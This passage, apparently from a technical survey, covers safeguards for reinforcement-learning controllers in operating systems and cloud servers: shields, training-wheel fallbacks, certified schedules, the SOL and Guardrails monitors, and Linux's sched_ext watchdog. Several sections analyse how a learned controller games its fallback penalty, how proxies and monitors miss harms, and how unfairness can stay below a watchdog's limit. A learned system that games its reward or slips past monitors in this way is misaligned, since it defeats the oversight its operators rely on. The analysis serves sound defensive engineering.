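3. A variant of the deep Q-network then makes a decision every 0.2 seconds and uses the predicted latency to compute its reward.
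4. Whenever longer latency measurements become available, RAPID uses them to correct the model.

In one example with the Redis database as the important program, the controller reached a stable policy about 50 seconds after the initial sampling. It made a decision every 0.2 seconds, so that took 250 decisions. A controller that waits five seconds for each measurement would have made 10 in the same time. The researchers built a slower controller of this kind for comparison, with the same network, actions and reward, and its choices remained erratic. They report that RAPID learns in minutes instead of hours, improves quality of service by a factor of nine and speeds up the batch jobs by 19% to 43%.

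RAPID's tests all ran on a single real server with benchmark programs, and the controller had few choices to learn. Decima has a much larger problem because it must handle any combination of jobs and stages. RAPID's reward is also a proxy, based on a model that predicts 99th-percentile latency from counters. With 20 training samples, the predictions were off by 33 milliseconds on average before correction. If a new workload changes the relation between the counters and latency, the controller will optimise a wrong prediction until enough real measurements arrive. Using the proxy lets RAPID learn faster, but it brings some of the risk of a misspecified reward.

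More recent projects mostly try to gather the experience before deployment. The LDOS team, in its post for SIGOPS, notes that collecting detailed data from live systems takes substantial resources, and wants to add synthetic data. It found that existing language models could not generate system traces that were realistic and varied enough, so it trained its own, TraceLLM (2025). The model generates records of calls between the small services that make up a cloud application. The team plans to retrain policies offline, which avoids exploration on the live machine but still requires collecting data about the new workload and training on it. Until that is done, the outdated policy keeps making decisions unless the system has something safer to switch to.

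## Shields and fallback policies

A half-trained or outdated policy can still run on a live machine if a trusted component can overrule it. The strictest such component is a shield, which checks every action before it takes effect. If the controller proposes action *a* in state *s*, the machine carries out

shield(s, a) = a, if a is in Safe(s)

shield(s, a) = f(s), otherwise

Here Safe(s) is the set of safe actions in state *s*, and *f* is a fallback policy, a simple trusted rule that always picks an action from that set. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns robots, counts an action as safe only if the fallback can keep the system safe from every state the action might lead to. Checking only the next state would not be enough, because a car one metre from a cliff at full speed has not fallen yet but can no longer brake in time.

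### Computing the safe set

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard way to find Safe(s). The method needs a rough model of how the environment can behave and a specification of what must never happen. The designer writes the specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about events over time, such as "the queue is always shorter than 100".

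Their main example is a controller that opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. According to the model, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The method then treats the environment as an opponent:

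1. Combine the specification and the model into a game, in which the environment chooses how the water level changes and the controller chooses the valve setting. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
2. Mark every state that breaks the specification.
3. Mark every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state, whatever the controller does. Repeat until there is nothing left to mark.
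4. Allow only actions that lead to unmarked states.

The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, in which up to 6 litres can flow in and possibly none flow out. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres in three seconds with the valve closed. A program computed the shield in less than a second.

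The guarantee holds during and after training, for any learner, however well it performs. The shield also interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some behaviour that the model allows could then cause a violation.

But the guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model predicts. If the tank fills at 3 litres a second, the game moves to a state that the method counts as won, because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model. Every action from that state also counts as winning, so the shield no longer blocks any action.

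Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields only in simulation, on robots in small grids, a car circling a block, the Atari game *Seaquest* and a water tank. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing when training ended. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented every safety violation without changing the score.

### Why an operating system is hard to shield

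Unlike the flow through a water pipe, the number of requests that users might send in the next second has no known maximum. Suppose a server can finish 100 requests per interval, and 60 arrive on average but up to 150 can. A cautious model must allow for 150 arrivals in every interval. The queue could then grow by 50 per interval whatever the controller does, so step 3 marks every state and no shield exists. Assuming a lower maximum would produce a shield, but its guarantee would hold only until arrivals exceeded that maximum. The designer could also add an action that rejects requests, but the shield would then protect the queue by refusing some users' requests.

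The number of states is another obstacle. Ten queues of up to 100 requests each have about 10²⁰ combinations of lengths. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the model needs to include only the details that matter for safety, so a designer might track just the longest queue. The model must then cover the worst case for the other nine, so the shield will block many harmless actions.

The method also covers only rules that a system can break at a definite moment. It covers "no task waits more than 100 milliseconds" but not "every task eventually runs", because a task that has waited an hour might still run in the next second. A designer therefore has to choose a time limit to protect the starved job in the earlier example.

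Later tools require less work but still depend on a model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that computes a shield once, before training, from a model that the user doesn't have to write or inspect. Its demonstrations use small grid worlds with lava or a pursuer. A kernel has no similarly complete set of rules from which to derive a model.

*RECREG* (2026) learns the fallback instead, by training a second policy to make unsafe states as unlikely as possible. The main policy acts as long as the backup policy can probably stay safe from the current state. The system satisfies the specification with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that the backup is safe enough from the start and the risks allowed at each step add up to no more than ε. This limit on total risk is severe for a server that never stops. At one decision a second, a constant risk of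 one in a million per decision uses up an ε of 5% in about 14 hours, so the risk allowed per decision has to keep shrinking towards zero. The shield can also let unsafe actions through early on, while the backup is still learning.

### Training wheels

In 2019 Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, proposed a simpler safeguard that needs no model of the workload. They named it after the training wheels on a child's bicycle. Their controller is a load balancer that sends each request to one of ten servers and sets a timeout for hedging it. The design works as follows:

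1. Before each decision, check the safety condition, which is that the longest queue holds fewer than 100 requests.
2. If the condition holds, a neural network chooses the server and one of seven timeouts.
3. If it fails, a fallback policy takes over. It sends every request to the server with the shortest queue, with no duplicates, until all the queues are empty.
4. Add a penalty to the controller's costs for as long as the fallback is active.
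5. Make the network explore more if takeovers suddenly become frequent, then gradually less.

The key condition is whether requests arrive faster, over the long run, than the servers can finish them. The load balancer cannot measure this directly, so it uses the length of the longest queue as a proxy. The fallback policy doesn't have to be fast, but it must be able to recover from any state the neural network leaves the system in.

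A shield rejects a bad action in advance, whereas training wheels intervene only after bad actions have produced a long queue. Alshiekh and colleagues shielded a car and a *Seaquest* player that both used deep Q-networks, so Mao and colleagues are too harsh in describing shields as limited to problems small enough for a table of states. The larger practical difference is that training wheels need only a queue limit and a shortest-queue rule, which a developer can write in a few lines.

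### A penalty for using the fallback

With the penalty, the controller tries to minimise

Σ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) Mᵢ + c Σ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) Fᵢ

Here tᵢ is the time of decision *i*, Mᵢ is the number of unfinished requests, and Fᵢ is 1 while the fallback is active and 0 otherwise. The first sum is the total time that requests spend in the system. Mao and colleagues set *c* to 500, so a second under the fallback carries the same penalty as 500 extra requests waiting for a second.

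Without the second sum, the controller learns to trigger the fallback. Suppose an untrained policy keeps 300 unfinished requests in the system on average, while the fallback keeps 50. The controller can then improve fastest by filling one queue to 100 as quickly as possible, because the fallback takes over and the cost falls from 300 to 50 per second. A well-trained network might reach 30, but gradient methods can get there only through small changes to the current policy. Filling the queue a little more slowly postpones the takeover and raises the cost, so the controller keeps overloading the queue. Users then get the fallback's service, interrupted by these overloads, and the controller never learns to balance load.

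The penalty raises the fallback's loss in this example to 550 per second, which is worse than even the untrained policy's. The penalty works only if *c* is larger than the amount by which a takeover reduces the number of waiting requests. If the untrained policy kept 700 requests waiting, a takeover would reduce that number by 650, and a penalty of 500 would be too small.

The rule for exploration adjusts the weight of the entropy bonus, which makes the network's choices more random. After 500,000 decisions without a takeover, the system treats the policy as settled. If the safety condition then fails, each violation raises the weight by 1, up to a maximum of 10. After that, further violations have no effect until another long period without a takeover, and the weight falls by 0.0001 per decision, reaching zero after 100,000 decisions. The maximum is important because random choices also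 fill queues, so without it exploration could cause violations that lead to more exploration. Mao and colleagues set these numbers by hand and doubt that they would suit other systems.

### When the safeguard leaves the best policy unchanged

A safeguard might protect the servers but prevent the controller from ever finding the best policy. Mao and colleagues analyse an idealised safeguard, under which the controller can never leave a forbidden state and receives a reward of −∞ there. They prove that if the best policy for the original problem never enters a forbidden state, it is still the best policy with this safeguard in place.

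The proof identifies the "doomed" states, from which every action risks leading to a forbidden state, immediately or later. All doomed states have a value of −∞. The best policy never visits them, so its return is the same in both problems. Every other policy's return is the same as before or lower, so the best policy remains optimal.

The theorem therefore depends on where the designer puts the threshold. In the experiment, the servers' speeds could differ by up to a factor of seven. Suppose one server finishes 70 requests a second, another finishes 10, and 160 requests arrive at once. The best plan sends 140 to the fast server and 20 to the slow one, and both finish in 2 seconds. A limit of 100 forbids this plan. The best remaining plan sends 99 requests to the fast server and 61 to the slow one, which needs 6.1 seconds. This is about three times as long, and more training cannot shorten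 it while the limit stays at 100. A limit of 150 would allow the original plan, but the safeguard would react later to a real overload.

Taken literally, the condition fails even in the paper's own simulation. Requests arrive at random, so 1,000 could arrive before any server finishes one. At least one of the ten queues would then reach 100, so no policy is certain to avoid the forbidden states, and every state is doomed. The theorem is still a useful guide if the best policy almost never reaches the limit, because the finite penalty of 500 then changes its expected cost very little.

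### The load-balancer experiment

Mao and colleagues tested the design on ten simulated servers. While the controller kept learning, they changed the workload three times without warning. They first made small requests more common, then doubled the arrival rate, and finally shuffled the servers' speeds.

After each workload change, the old policy soon pushed a queue past 100 requests and the fallback took over. The network explored more, adapted and settled again. No queue reached 300 requests, and response times stayed below the 100-millisecond target. Without the safeguard, the controller duplicated too many requests and the queues grew without limit within the first 1% of the experiment.

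Queues can pass 100 because a takeover does not undo earlier decisions. The fallback never adds a request to the longest queue if a shorter one exists, but requests the network has already sent probably still time out and produce duplicates.

After adapting, the controller's mean and 90th-percentile response times were 9.8% lower than those of the best heuristic on the first workload and 11.5% lower on the third. The heuristics used a fixed timeout and a fixed number of copies. An engineer could write a stronger heuristic, such as one that stops hedging when the servers are busy.

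The researchers claim that a controller with training wheels never performs worse than its fallback, but the experiment contradicts this for short periods. Early in training, the controller regularly broke the safety condition and occasionally exceeded the 100-millisecond target. Each time, it had first built up a queue that a shortest-queue rule would probably have avoided. The safeguard limits how severe these failures get and how long they last.

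Later work has strengthened the theory more than the practical evidence. Wigmore and colleagues proved stability for the same kind of takeover, but they too tested their controller only in simulation.

### Certified fallback schedules

A safeguard can give a much stronger guarantee when designers know the system's essential work in advance. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (Blanco, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler for neural networks that run on six specialised chips, as they might in a vehicle or a robot. Some jobs recur at fixed intervals and have hard deadlines, which the system must never miss. The designers know the longest time each step of these jobs can take on each chip. Other jobs arrive unpredictably and have soft deadlines, so a late result only makes the service worse.

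Before the system starts, a program builds a reference schedule that contains only the hard jobs, gives every step its worst-case time and meets every deadline. If someone later submits another hard job that the program cannot fit into the schedule, the system refuses it.

Every 5 milliseconds, a reinforcement-learning controller proposes a schedule for the next short interval that mixes hard and soft jobs. It may run a hard job earlier than planned or on a different chip. The check chooses a cutoff time for each chip, at which no hard step is in progress, and accepts the proposal if

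- the hard steps run in the right order, on chips that can run them, one at a time on each chip;
- every final step of a hard job in the proposal meets that job's deadline;
- by the cutoff, the proposal completes every hard step that the reference schedule would have completed;
- no completed step finishes too late for a later step that depends on it and still has its place in the reference schedule.

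If all four conditions hold, every unfinished hard step can still run in its original slot, so the reference schedule remains possible. If any condition fails, the system discards the proposal along with its soft jobs and follows the reference schedule for that interval. Either way, the next interval begins with a workable plan for the hard jobs, so they always meet their deadlines, whatever the controller proposes. The proof assumes that no step exceeds its worst-case time.

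The check can reject proposals that would have been safe. An exact test would take too long, because even simple versions of the problem are hard to solve. Blanco and colleagues give the example of three jobs of 6 time units each on two identical processors, with 10 units available on each. The jobs need only 18 of the 20 available units, yet they do not fit unless one of them can be split.

In a simulator, no hard job missed its deadline. When soft jobs arrived every 10 milliseconds on average, the controller completed 81.4% of them on time, compared with 59.5% for the best competitor, which used the same check. The worst-served client had 62.1% of its jobs completed on time, twice the rate under the best competitor but below the lowest target of 70%.

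Blanco and colleagues report that the check very rarely rejected the controller's proposals. They credit the training reward, which included a large penalty for each missed hard deadline. Because rejections were so rare, the quality of the fallback made little difference. With 20 other reference schedules, the share of soft jobs completed on time stayed between 80.4% and 81.9%.

The researchers also tested the controller with the check switched off. It met 99.8% of the hard deadlines. At that rate, a machine with ten hard deadlines a second would miss one about every 50 seconds. The controller still completed 81.4% of the soft jobs on time, so the check had barely reduced the share of soft jobs that finished on time.

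This controller explores only during training and does not learn after deployment, so the check never had to guard against exploration in live use. The policy coped with one change in workload. After training on arrivals every 10 milliseconds, it completed 98.3% of soft jobs on time when they arrived every 40 milliseconds, slightly more than a policy trained at that slower rate.

A general-purpose operating system could use such a schedule for a few periodic tasks, such as audio processing. It could not build one for ordinary programs, because it isn't known in advance when they will need processor time or how much.

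### Overload and late detection

A shortest-queue fallback can empty the queues only if the servers have spare capacity. During an overload, the backlog grows under any policy that accepts every request. The fallback in the load-balancer design keeps control until every queue is empty, so the learner gets no further practice until the overload ends. A fallback for overloads has to reject requests, much as Blanco and colleagues' system refuses new hard jobs and discards soft ones, and someone has to decide whose requests to drop.

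An overload also makes the penalty misleading. A long queue looks the same whether the controller's duplicates or a surge of users caused it, and the penalty is 500 per second in both cases. This makes the controller's returns noisier, and it may learn to avoid an action only because it came before a surge.

Even when there is spare capacity, the fallback takes over only after the damage has begun. In the earlier hedging example, excessive duplicates make the backlog grow by 80 requests a second. The backlog reaches the threshold of 100 after 1.25 seconds, and a fallback that stops the duplicates can then clear it in one second. If the system checks the queues only every five seconds, the backlog can reach 500 and take five seconds to clear. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner, but it would also interrupt the learner during harmless bursts and might rule out the best policy.

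The safety condition is also a proxy, and it can fail to detect the harm. A scheduler that starves one long job may never have more than a few jobs waiting, so a limit on queue length would not trigger the fallback policy.

Some harm is also permanent. Mao and colleagues note that a fallback can restore a system if the effects of past actions fade with time, as they do in a queue. But if a memory controller terminates a program to free memory, no later policy can recover the unsaved work, so only a check before the action could prevent that loss.

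### Switching back and forth

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* warns that a shield can make a system oscillate at the edge of the safe region. Suppose the fallback takes over when a queue reaches 100 requests and returns control to the learned policy at 99. A bad learned policy immediately pushes the queue back to 100, and the two policies alternate many times a second. The queue stays near that length, so every request waits behind about 100 others for as long as the bad policy lasts.

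Separate thresholds for taking and returning control slow the alternation. If the fallback empties the queue before it returns control, then at the rates from the hedging example, the bad policy runs for 1.25 seconds and the fallback for 1 second in each cycle, and the queue averages about 50 requests. The safeguard in the hedging study by Hamadanian and colleagues also used two thresholds.

Wider gaps between thresholds do not remove every danger. The example from Ayesta and colleagues showed that a system can be unstable when a controller switches between two policies that are each stable alone. A designer therefore has to test the learner and fallback together, even if the fallback has run safely for years.

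### Lost experience

In the cycle just described, the fallback is in control 44% of the time. Mao and colleagues trained their network with an on-policy method, so training discards everything that happens under the fallback. It discards the most data just after the workload changes, when the fallback takes over most often and the controller most needs new data. An off-policy method could use this data, which Mao and colleagues proposed as future work. Wigmore and colleagues instead extended the theory of policy-gradient learning to cover a network and its fallback acting together.

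A shield that replaces single actions can also cause the learner to credit a reward to the wrong action. Suppose a controller proposes taking a core away from a busy service, but the shield leaves the core in place. If the learner attributes the good response time that follows to its own proposal, it will assign a high value to removing the core. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the part of the learner that estimates returns should learn from the action the machine carried out.

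Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to treat an action that the shield rejects. The learner can give the action a penalty, which makes the learner tend to avoid it in future, or the reward earned by the replacement action, which gives the learner no reason to avoid it. They conclude that the shield must stay in place after training with either method, since even a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

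With training wheels, the fallback policy always takes over when the queue exceeds 100 requests, so the network never trains on queues that long. A long period without takeovers shows that the network avoids long queues under the current workload, but gives no evidence that it could clear one.

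## Safety monitors in cloud nodes and in the kernel

A fallback that takes over at 100 queued requests works only if the queue count is right and the fallback gets processor time when it needs it, and neither is certain on a busy server. Engineers can add safety monitors, which check a controller's inputs, its decisions or the behaviour of the whole system at run time and trigger a corrective action when a check fails.

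Wang and colleagues built SOL, a framework from Microsoft and Stanford, to give learning agents on cloud servers a common set of monitors. It guards against four problems:

- A faulty counter or misconfigured driver supplies wrong data, and the model learns from it.
- The model is inaccurate even with good data, for example because the workload changes at random and has no pattern to learn.
- A prediction arrives too late, so the agent acts on data from a busy phase that has already ended.
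- The agent harms customers' programs for a reason outside its own code, for example because the provider is moving a virtual machine to another server at the same time.

Testing before deployment would not solve these problems. The model learns on the server, from a workload nobody has seen in advance, so engineers have no finished model to test.

### How SOL separates learning from acting

SOL runs each agent as two loops in separate threads. The model loop collects data, learns and makes predictions, while the actuator loop changes the machine's settings. The developer writes the functions for both loops, and SOL decides when to run them:

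1. The model loop reads a measurement, checks it and discards it if the check fails.
2. With enough valid measurements, the loop updates the model and makes a prediction that carries an expiry time. If too few arrive in time, it sends a default prediction, which can come from a safe heuristic.
3. Every few rounds, the loop checks the model's accuracy. While the accuracy is too low, SOL withholds the model's predictions and sends default ones. The model keeps learning, so it can recover.
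4. The actuator loop acts as soon as a prediction arrives. If it has no unexpired prediction within a set time, it takes a conservative action.
5. At regular intervals, SOL checks the agent's effect on the machine, whatever the state of the model. If it finds harm, it runs a corrective function and stops the actuator loop until the harm has passed.

The separate threads matter most when the server is busy. Learning takes far more computation than changing a setting, so the learner is more likely to fall behind. If both tasks ran in a single loop, the old setting would remain until the learner caught up.

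SOL also requires a clean-up function that stops the agent and returns the machine to a normal state. Operators can call it at any time, even if the agent has crashed, without knowing how the agent works.

Wang and colleagues built three agents with SOL. Only SmartOverclock, the frequency controller described earlier, uses what they call reinforcement learning. SmartHarvest lends customers' idle cores to other work. It uses a supervised classifier to predict how many cores the customers will need over the next 25 milliseconds.

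SmartMemory finds data that can move from fast memory chips to slower, cheaper ones. It uses a multi-armed bandit method to learn how often to scan each 2-megabyte region. Like full reinforcement learning, this method learns by trial, but it ignores how one choice affects later states.

| Check | SmartOverclock | SmartHarvest | SmartMemory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Instructions per second lie in the possible range | Readings lie in range, and customers have a core to spare | The scan reports no error |
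| Model | Overclocking earns enough extra reward over 10 seconds | Predictions seldom leave customers short of cores | Scans miss at most 25% of memory accesses |
| Late prediction | After 5 seconds, return to the normal frequency | After 100 milliseconds, return all cores | Leave the memory where it is |
| Effect on the machine | Processor is active enough to benefit | Customers' virtual cores seldom wait long for a real one | At most 20% of accesses go to slow memory |

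SmartHarvest's data check discards readings taken when a customer is using all of its cores, which a range check would accept. If the customer has eight cores, the counter reads eight whether its programs needed eight or twelve. A model trained on such readings would learn to predict too little demand.

### What happened when the agents failed

Wang and colleagues tested the agents on one server with benchmark programs and introduced the faults themselves.

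| Agent | Fault | Effect without the safeguard | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock | 5% of readings out of range | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| SmartOverclock | Model always picks the top frequency for a disk-bound program | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| SmartOverclock | Model stops for 30 seconds as the workload goes idle | 36% more power | 3% more power |
| SmartHarvest | Model learns from periods when customers use every core | 99th-percentile latency up to 40% higher | Well under 10% higher |
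| SmartHarvest | Predictions arrive 1 second late as demand rises | Latency up to 30% higher | Increase up to three times smaller |

With the 268% increase, the server drew almost 3.7 times as much power as it would have with a working model. The same broken model did not harm a storage program that always benefits from a high frequency, so a fault like this can stay hidden until the workload changes.

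The SmartMemory test shows why an agent needs more than one check. The test alternated 150 seconds of a Java benchmark with 80 seconds of sleep, a pattern designed to be hard to learn. The target was to serve at least 80% of memory accesses from fast memory. Without safeguards, the agent met the target 66% of the time.

The check on slow-memory accesses corrected sudden violations immediately, but took minutes when the model stayed inaccurate for several rounds. The accuracy check prevented this second kind of violation by withholding the bad predictions. With all the safeguards, the agent met the target 90% of the time.

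These results are good evidence that the safeguards work against faults their designers expected, but weaker evidence about faults in production, because the researchers chose each fault to suit a particular safeguard. Out-of-range readings, for example, are the easiest kind of bad data to detect. If a processor can complete at most four instructions per cycle at 2.3 GHz, the check rejects any reading above 9.2 billion instructions a second. A faulty counter that reports 4 billion when the true figure is 2 billion would pass the check.

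### Rules for the whole kernel

SOL's monitors belong to individual agents, which Saxena, Chen and colleagues see as its main weakness. Several learned policies may affect the same outcome, such as the time a program waits for memory, and each can stay within its own limits while their combined effect is bad. The researchers also object that SOL leaves too much work to developers, who must write every check as a function.

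The first criticism needs qualifying, because a SOL agent can monitor effects beyond its own decisions. SmartHarvest, for example, measures how long customers' virtual cores wait. But each agent has its own corrective function, which can't resolve a problem that several agents cause together.

Saxena, Chen and colleagues propose Guardrails, a framework in which kernel developers state a property that must hold and an action to take when it does not. These properties fall into six kinds.

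| Property | What the monitor checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | The inputs resemble the training data | Compare the range and quartiles of recent inputs with those in training |
| Robust decisions | Similar inputs lead to similar decisions | A network controller does not overreact to noise |
| Legal outputs | The decision is possible | The model allocates no more memory than the machine has |
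| Decision quality | The policy performs well enough | A cache policy beats discarding items at random |
| Overhead | The policy gains more time than it uses | A model's calculations do not cancel out its benefit |
| Fairness and liveness | Every task makes progress | Scheduling delays stay within limits |

The monitor can log the problem, replace the learned policy with a trusted one, request retraining, or lower the priority of some tasks or kill them. Saxena, Chen and colleagues reserve the last action for cases where a fallback is not feasible, because it harms some programs to help others.

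Each property consists of a rule that must hold and a trigger that determines when the rule is checked, either at fixed intervals or whenever the kernel calls a particular function. If a rule takes a lot of computation to check, a developer can therefore check it less often without rewriting it.

Some rules need data from many parts of the kernel. One such rule requires the average page fault over 10 seconds to take less than 2 milliseconds. Guardrails provides a shared store where those parts can save their measurements. A compiler is meant to turn the rules into kernel modules or eBPF programs, which are small programs that the kernel checks for safety before running them. In the slides for their 2025 talk, Saxena and colleagues still listed seamless compilation as an open problem.

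Saxena, Chen and colleagues argue that systems with shields still need these monitors. The system model behind a shield is only approximate, so someone still has to check what the running system does.

### The LinnOS test

The researchers tried one guardrail on LinnOS, a system that uses supervised learning to predict whether a solid-state drive will complete a request quickly. The model uses the delays of recent requests and the number still waiting. If it predicts a slow response, the kernel cancels the request and sends it to another drive that holds a copy of the data.

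A false submit occurs when the model predicts a fast answer but the drive is slow. The guardrail checked once a second whether false submits exceeded 5%. If they did, it switched off the model and the kernel returned to its default behaviour. LinnOS needed only small changes to record the rate of false submits and check whether the model was still on.

During the test, the rate crossed the limit and the guardrail switched the model off. Average latency then fell below that of LinnOS without the guardrail. The result appears in a single plot, with no figures for the size of the improvement or for false alarms. The test shows that the mechanism can work, but not how well the rule would suit other drives and workloads.

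False alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose 4% of predictions are false submits in the long run, which the rule allows, and the monitor counts them over only the last second. If the drive receives 1,000 independent requests a second, the count will exceed 50 by chance in about one check out of 20, so the guardrail would probably switch off an acceptable model within a minute. At 10,000 requests a second, the same rule would almost never raise a false alarm.

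The published rule also has no step that switches the model back on. An engineer could add one, but the kernel would need evidence that the model had recovered. SOL gets this evidence by letting the model keep learning and predicting while withholding its predictions from the actuator.

Rules about decision quality are harder to check. Saxena and colleagues' slides give the example of testing every 10 seconds whether a learned policy outperforms the default. Suppose latency has a mean and standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, as in the earlier calculation, and the system records it every half-second, which gives 20 measurements in 10 seconds. Even with 20 independent measurements for each policy, the check would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 89 milliseconds, so a policy with 20% higher mean latency would usually pass.

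### How Linux removes a faulty scheduler

Linux already has a recovery mechanism for processor schedulers that developers load through sched_ext. The Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class* page promises that the system keeps its integrity whatever the loaded scheduler does. The kernel aborts the scheduler and returns every task to the default one if

- it detects an internal error;
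- a task that is ready to run has waited too long;
- the program that loaded the scheduler ends;
- someone presses an emergency key combination.

The kernel also blocks some bad decisions without removing the scheduler. If the scheduler picks a core that a task isn't allowed to use, the kernel ignores the choice and selects another core.

*Implement runnable task stall watchdog* (Vernet, 2022) introduced the check for waiting tasks. The kernel records when each task becomes ready to run, and a watchdog regularly scans the waiting tasks. If any has waited longer than the limit, the kernel aborts the scheduler. Because the watchdog could itself get stuck, the processor's regular timer interrupt also checks that the watchdog has run recently.

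The limit is 30 seconds by default, and a developer can lower it but not raise it. Heo (2025) kept the same limit in a later version of the source code. In Vernet's design, the watchdog scans the tasks at intervals of half the limit, so with the default setting a task could wait up to about 45 seconds before the kernel acts. In one of Vernet's test logs, the limit was 5 seconds, but the watchdog reported a task only after it had waited 6.5 seconds.

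During recovery, the kernel uses a simple bypass mode. By default, each task runs for 5 milliseconds at a time, and the kernel rebalances tasks across the cores every half-second. The kernel also records the scheduler's state so that developers can look for the fault.

This mechanism also protects production machines. The Phoronix article *Linux's sched_ext Has Plans For GPU Awareness, Energy-Aware Abstractions* mentions a 2025 talk in which Meta's engineers described how the company's servers run a sched_ext scheduler also used on the Steam Deck games console. That scheduler is hand-written, but the kernel would remove a learned one in the same way.

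Thirty seconds is far too long for most services, so the watchdog keeps the machine usable but does not keep responses fast. A developer can add a stricter test, because Heo's list of reasons for removal includes errors that the scheduler raises itself. A learned scheduler could, for example, measure how long tasks wait and raise an error if too many wait over 100 milliseconds.

### Models that only advise the kernel

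*Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel* (Dubeyko, February 2026) proposes running learned models outside the kernel, as ordinary programs, because kernel code can't directly use floating-point arithmetic and training could slow the whole machine. A small component in the kernel, called a proxy, would send the model data, receive its recommendations, measure how well they work and report back. The proposal covers machine learning in general rather than reinforcement learning in particular.

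The proxy can use the recommendations in four modes:

| Mode | Use of the model's recommendations |
|---|---|
| Emergency | None, because the system is in a critical state or the recommendations are useless |
| Learning | Tried on some operations to find out how good the model is |
| Collaboration | Used for half of all operations |
| Recommendation | Used because they work better than the hand-written algorithm |

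If the recommendations become inefficient, the proxy returns to learning mode. This resembles SOL's accuracy check, but with several levels of trust instead of two. Dubeyko doesn't say how much evidence the proxy needs before it changes mode.

Borisov, in *New Proposal Explores Machine Learning Assistance for Linux Kernel Behavior*, emphasises that the kernel would remain in control and the models would only advise it. This limits the harm from a crashed model, since the kernel still has its hand-written algorithm. But a kernel that follows bad advice in half of its operations can slow down every program on the machine, so the design's safety depends on how the proxy evaluates the advice.

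Other kernel developers were sceptical. Kara (2026), who works at SUSE, was responding to Dubeyko's example of a file system that uses a model to choose which areas of a disk to clean up. He wrote that the kernel already has several ways to get a decision from an outside program, and that such an interface tends to cause deadlocks and security problems unless it is narrow and well defined.

A machine that is short of memory may have to write data to disk to free some. If the write waits for the model's decision, and the model needs memory to decide, neither can proceed. A time limit like the one in SOL's actuator loop would avoid this deadlock, as long as the kernel can decide without the model when the time runs out. Emergency mode could also help, but only if the kernel enters it before starting to wait.

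Corbet (2026) asked for documentation and a real use of the library. Dubeyko agreed that it needed documentation and called the patches a "first small step". On 11 February, Dubeyko wrote that he was starting work on a version for DAMON, the part of Linux that monitors how programs use memory. According to Borisov, the patches were meant to gather comments and had not yet entered the main kernel. In March, a paper by Dubeyko (2026) with the same title as the proposal still described the library as a proof of concept.

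### Harms that nobody specified

A monitor can detect only the harms that someone thought to measure, whether the policy is learned or hand-written. *Linux 7.2 Reverts DRM Scheduler Change After Serious GPU Regressions* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a recent failure of this kind. While preparing Linux 7.2, developers changed the default rule for sharing a graphics processor from first in, first out to one meant to share time more fairly, so that no program could dominate the processor or starve another.

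A user with an AMD graphics card then reported that a game dropped to about 10 frames a second or froze when the processor was almost fully loaded. Sometimes the whole desktop stopped responding, though sound kept playing. The old rule passed long stress tests under similar conditions. Developers found a partial fix, but some stuttering remained. They therefore restored the old rule in August 2026, just before the final release, and marked the fair rule as experimental.

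A monitor for starvation might not have caught this, because a game running at 10 frames a second is still making progress. A rule about the time between frames would have caught it, but someone would have had to think of that rule first. Instead, a person noticed the problem and compared the two policies.

Such a comparison would be harder for a controller that learns on each machine. Two computers with the same kernel could have different policies, and a policy might change before a developer could reproduce the fault. Saxena, Chen and colleagues similarly argue that debugging is difficult because it may be impossible to recreate the exact inputs that led a model to a decision. Engineers could make debugging easier by regularly saving the policy and its recent inputs.

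### Unfairness that stays below the limit

Linux's watchdog measures how long a task has waited since it last ran. A scheduler could therefore give a task 5 milliseconds every 29 seconds without triggering the watchdog. At that rate, the task would need 200 turns to complete one second of work, which would take more than an hour and a half.

A shorter limit does not remove this weakness. In the earlier example, where short jobs took 99% of the processor, the long job could run for about 0.01 milliseconds after each short one. The long job never waited much more than a millisecond at a time, but it took 100 seconds to do one second of work. A rule that no task may wait more than 100 milliseconds would detect a job that never runs, but it would not detect this long job.

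A monitor has to add up the processor time each task receives over a longer period to catch unfairness that builds up slowly. Saxena, Chen and colleagues suggest tracking cumulative use and delay for each program. The developer must then decide what share is fair, since the owner of an overnight backup may want it to run slowly.

### Checks that share the reward's mistakes

Like rewards, monitors use measurable quantities in place of the real goal. For example, SmartOverclock's last check measures the share of cycles in which the processor is working and not stalled. If the share is low, a higher frequency would bring little benefit, so the agent returns to the normal frequency.

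The busy-waiting program from the earlier example can pass all of SmartOverclock's checks, so the agent could keep wasting electricity. The program's instruction counts are within the possible range, the predictions can arrive on time, the reward rises with the frequency, and the processor is active throughout.

The LinnOS rule misses a different kind of error, unnecessary cancellations. A model that predicted a slow answer for every request would never make a false submit, so it would pass even though the kernel would cancel every request and send it elsewhere. A second rule could limit unnecessary cancellations, but the kernel can't easily count them because it has no measurement of how fast the first drive would have been.

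Extra rules can also conflict with each other. Suppose one monitor lowers a batch job's priority whenever page faults are slow, and another raises the priority of any task that has waited too long. The batch job's priority could then rise and fall indefinitely. Saxena, Chen and colleagues recognise this danger and leave it as an open problem.

### Programs that set off the monitor on purpose

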